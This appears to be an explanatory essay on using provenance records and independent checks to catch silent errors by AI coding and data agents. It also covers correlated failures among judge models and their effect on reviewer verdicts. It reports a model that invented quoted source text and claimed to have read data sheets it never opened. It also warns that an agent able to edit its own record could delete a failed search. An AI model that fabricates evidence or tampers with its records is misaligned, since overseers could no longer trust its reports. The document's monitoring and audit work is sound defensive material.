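A claim can be true even when its evidence is poor. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had a model answer 100 questions by writing database queries, with three different prompts. Depending on the prompt, 46% to 59% of the correct answers came from queries that failed their checks. For example, a query could omit a necessary filter and still produce the right answer because the filter happened to make no difference to that data. The percentages are imprecise because each prompt produced only 20 to 24 correct answers. The checks compared the model's queries with reference queries, so they may have rejected some legitimate alternatives.

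The same thing can happen with deletions. An agent that always searches only the main repository will be right about every function whose callers are all there. Its record of successful deletions may look excellent until it deletes a function called only by a scheduled job outside that repository.

Finally, the reviewer can correct one input and make the judgement again. Suppose the tax report last ran on 31 March:

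| Input corrected | Text search | Logs | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Definition only | No calls in 30 days | Unused |
| Newest version of the main repository | Definition only | No calls in 30 days | Unused |
| Scheduler's repository added | Definition and configuration file | No calls in 30 days | In use |
| Logs extended to 92 days | Definition only | One call, on 31 March | In use |

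Updating the checkout makes no difference, so an old checkout did not cause the error. Correcting either of the other two inputs would have prevented it. The team can change one input at a time to find which gap mattered, then use the records to find other deletions with the same gap. If the agent removed 40 other functions after searching only the main repository, the team knows to recheck those 40.

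The new judgement should start from a point before the agent read the flawed input. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that chose which chemical compounds to test for heart-safety risks. Silent numerical errors in its input had changed 39 of its decisions. Replacing the faulty file after the agent had read it corrected none of them, since its history still contained the old values. Returning the agent to its state before the read and supplying verified values corrected all 39. For a deletion, the simplest equivalent is to start a new session with the full list of repositories.

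Checking the source again helps but is not always enough. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models that detected a problem succeeded in 66% of runs if they called the original tool again and in 39% if they did not. Some obtained usable evidence and still went wrong, for instance by later replacing it with their own assumption.

### What records have caught

Most experiments on flawed inputs come from outside coding. The ToolUniverse audit concerns biology, RITE concerns online commerce, and Dutta and Moharir's traces come from database questions. They show how agents handle bad inputs, but their error rates may not apply to agents that delete code.

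The closest study of coding agents examines security repairs. In *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (October 2026), Bai, Waseem and colleagues traced 95 patches that passed the available checks but still contained a vulnerability. The patches came from 3,684 usable runs with six agent systems and six models.

| Where the vulnerable code came from | Patches |
|---|---|
| It was already in the input file | 73 |
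| The agent introduced it | 19 |
| The researchers could not locate it | 3 |

In the 73 cases, the researchers had asked the agents to repair the flawed files, and the agents left the flaw in place. The equivalent in a cleanup is a missed deletion. These cases do not show that a bad input misled the agent. The percentages may also be unstable, because the 95 patches come from only 19 tasks, and one task supplied 16 of them.

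The study does show why a diff is not enough to explain an error. For the 73 inherited flaws, no edit introduced the vulnerable code, so Bai and colleagues looked for the cause in the record of each run. They traced 41 of these failures to a step where the agent could have addressed the security requirement but didn't mention it, and another 31 to a defence that proved inadequate. A language model scored the steps, and a second model's results matched less often on the exact step than on the type of failure. When an agent wrongly deletes code, the decisive mistake may likewise be a search it never ran, which wouldn't appear in the diff.

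Automatically checking records of tool calls can catch some failures. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a model that reported the correct values from data sheets for electronic components without opening them. A formatting setting had blocked its tools, and it made up the source text it quoted. Checking the values found no errors, but the record showed no tool calls.

Ye and Lin then wrote two rules for answers with correct values. One flags runs in which the agent never opened the document, and the other flags runs in which the agent opened it but used neither the text search nor the table reader. The rules caught all 50 failures that the researchers planted and flagged none of 207 normal runs. This perfect score is less impressive because the researchers created the failures by withholding the same tools that the rules check for.

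Both rules check whether the agent used its tools, so they cannot detect when it has read the wrong document. In 100 further runs, the tools returned either nothing or the contents of an unrelated data sheet. Only eight runs produced an answer. All eight answers were wrong, and six accurately reported what was in the unrelated sheet. A better check searched the intended document for the text the agent had quoted. It flagged all 11 runs in which the agent received the unrelated sheet and saved a quotation.

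A rule that requires a search before every deletion would have the same weakness. The agent that deleted `build_tax_report` did search, so it would pass. A better rule would compare the repositories in the record with the list of those that could contain a caller.

Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 silent failures in a system in daily use, which went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the system's output found about 70% of them. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, partly because Wu counted only failures that had escaped the automated checks.

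In one of these incidents, a fault filled a data store with error messages. A language model asked to summarise the day's notes treated them as news and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model did roughly what it was asked to do with the text it received. Wu's main repair was to send error messages to a separate channel to keep them out of the data. All 22 incidents come from one system, and Wu classified them with the AI model that had helped build it, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

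### Why two checks may be worth little more than one

Teams often respond to silent errors by adding another check. This helps much less if both checks depend on the same flawed input.

Suppose a needed function has one caller, and there is a 10% chance that the team's list of repositories omits the place where that caller is. If the list is complete, a check still has a 5% chance of missing the caller for some other reason. One check therefore misses it with probability

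0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%.

If two checks were fully independent, both would miss the caller with probability 0.145², or 2.1%. But if they use the same list, an omission defeats both at once, and the probability is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05² = 10.2%.

The next table also shows how this affects the deletions that the checks approve, assuming that 20% of the proposed deletions would remove needed code and that the checks approve every deletion of unneeded code.

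| Checks | Chance that all miss the caller | Share of approved deletions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| Two with the same list | 10.2% | 2.5% |
| Ten with the same list | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Two with independently compiled lists | 2.1% | 0.5% |

Repeating a check with the same list cannot bring the chance of a miss below 10%. Adding a second check with its own list reduces that chance far more than adding nine checks with the old one.

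A formula in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) expresses the loss as an effective number of independent checks:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of checks and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The *k* checks count as *k* independent checks if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0), and as one if they always fail together (φ = 1). For the two checks with the same list, φ is about 0.66, so they count as about 1.2 independent checks.

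Using different models does not eliminate shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models judging the same items were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and varying the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Neither study concerns code, and their models shared errors even without a faulty tool or a missing repository.

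Jeffries measured what happens when the shared input is faulty. Three models each checked 30 false answers against the tool output those answers relied on. They accepted the false answers in all 90 checks when the output's wording was misleading, and rejected them in all 90 when the wording was clearer. The answers were the same both times, so the difference in verdicts came only from the wording of the tool output.

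Giving the reviewer better information works only if the reviewer also gets the right question. In a further test, Jeffries used 46 false answers that agents had written themselves, and two models checked each one:

| Question to the reviewer | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | Accepted 88 of 92 times | Accepted 56 of 92 times |
| Is the answer correct? | Accepted 90 of 92 times | Never accepted |

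A team that wants a second opinion on `build_tax_report` should therefore ask another model whether the function is safe to delete, rather than just whether the first agent's search results support deleting it. The reviewer should compile its own list of repositories, perhaps from the service that hosts them. The usage logs would be another good source, since they record scheduled runs even if nobody knows where the schedule is stored.

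The agent's search and the 212 passing tests both covered only the main repository, so they are not independent reasons to accept the deletion.

### What a record cannot show

Provenance shows where a claim came from, but not whether the source is true. The scheduler's configuration may still list a job that the company switched off last year. A hash can confirm that the agent read the right ticket, but the person who wrote the ticket may have misunderstood which report the company had retired. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge the same limit in their method, which checks the computation behind an answer but does not certify that the underlying data are complete.

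The record can also be wrong. An agent that can edit its own record can remove a failed search, so the record should be stored where the agent cannot write. Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems in their survey of 71 works reported any protection against tampering. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain from source to conclusion, so there is little evidence of how well complete provenance records work in practice.

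A record also has fields only for the problems somebody thought of. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the existing automated audit could not have fully prevented any of them. In 12 cases, no check had ever covered the cause. Checks added afterwards could at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15. A deletion record will probably develop in the same way. A team may start recording the dates its logs cover only after it has deleted a quarterly job.

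A script can save the command, exit status and hashes with almost no effort, but somebody has to maintain the list of repositories and find out how often each scheduled job runs. Full search outputs and logs take up storage, and the logs may contain customers' personal data. For a private function that only one file can call, recording the commit, the search and its result is probably enough. A fuller record is worth keeping for functions that other repositories, schedulers or customers can call by name.
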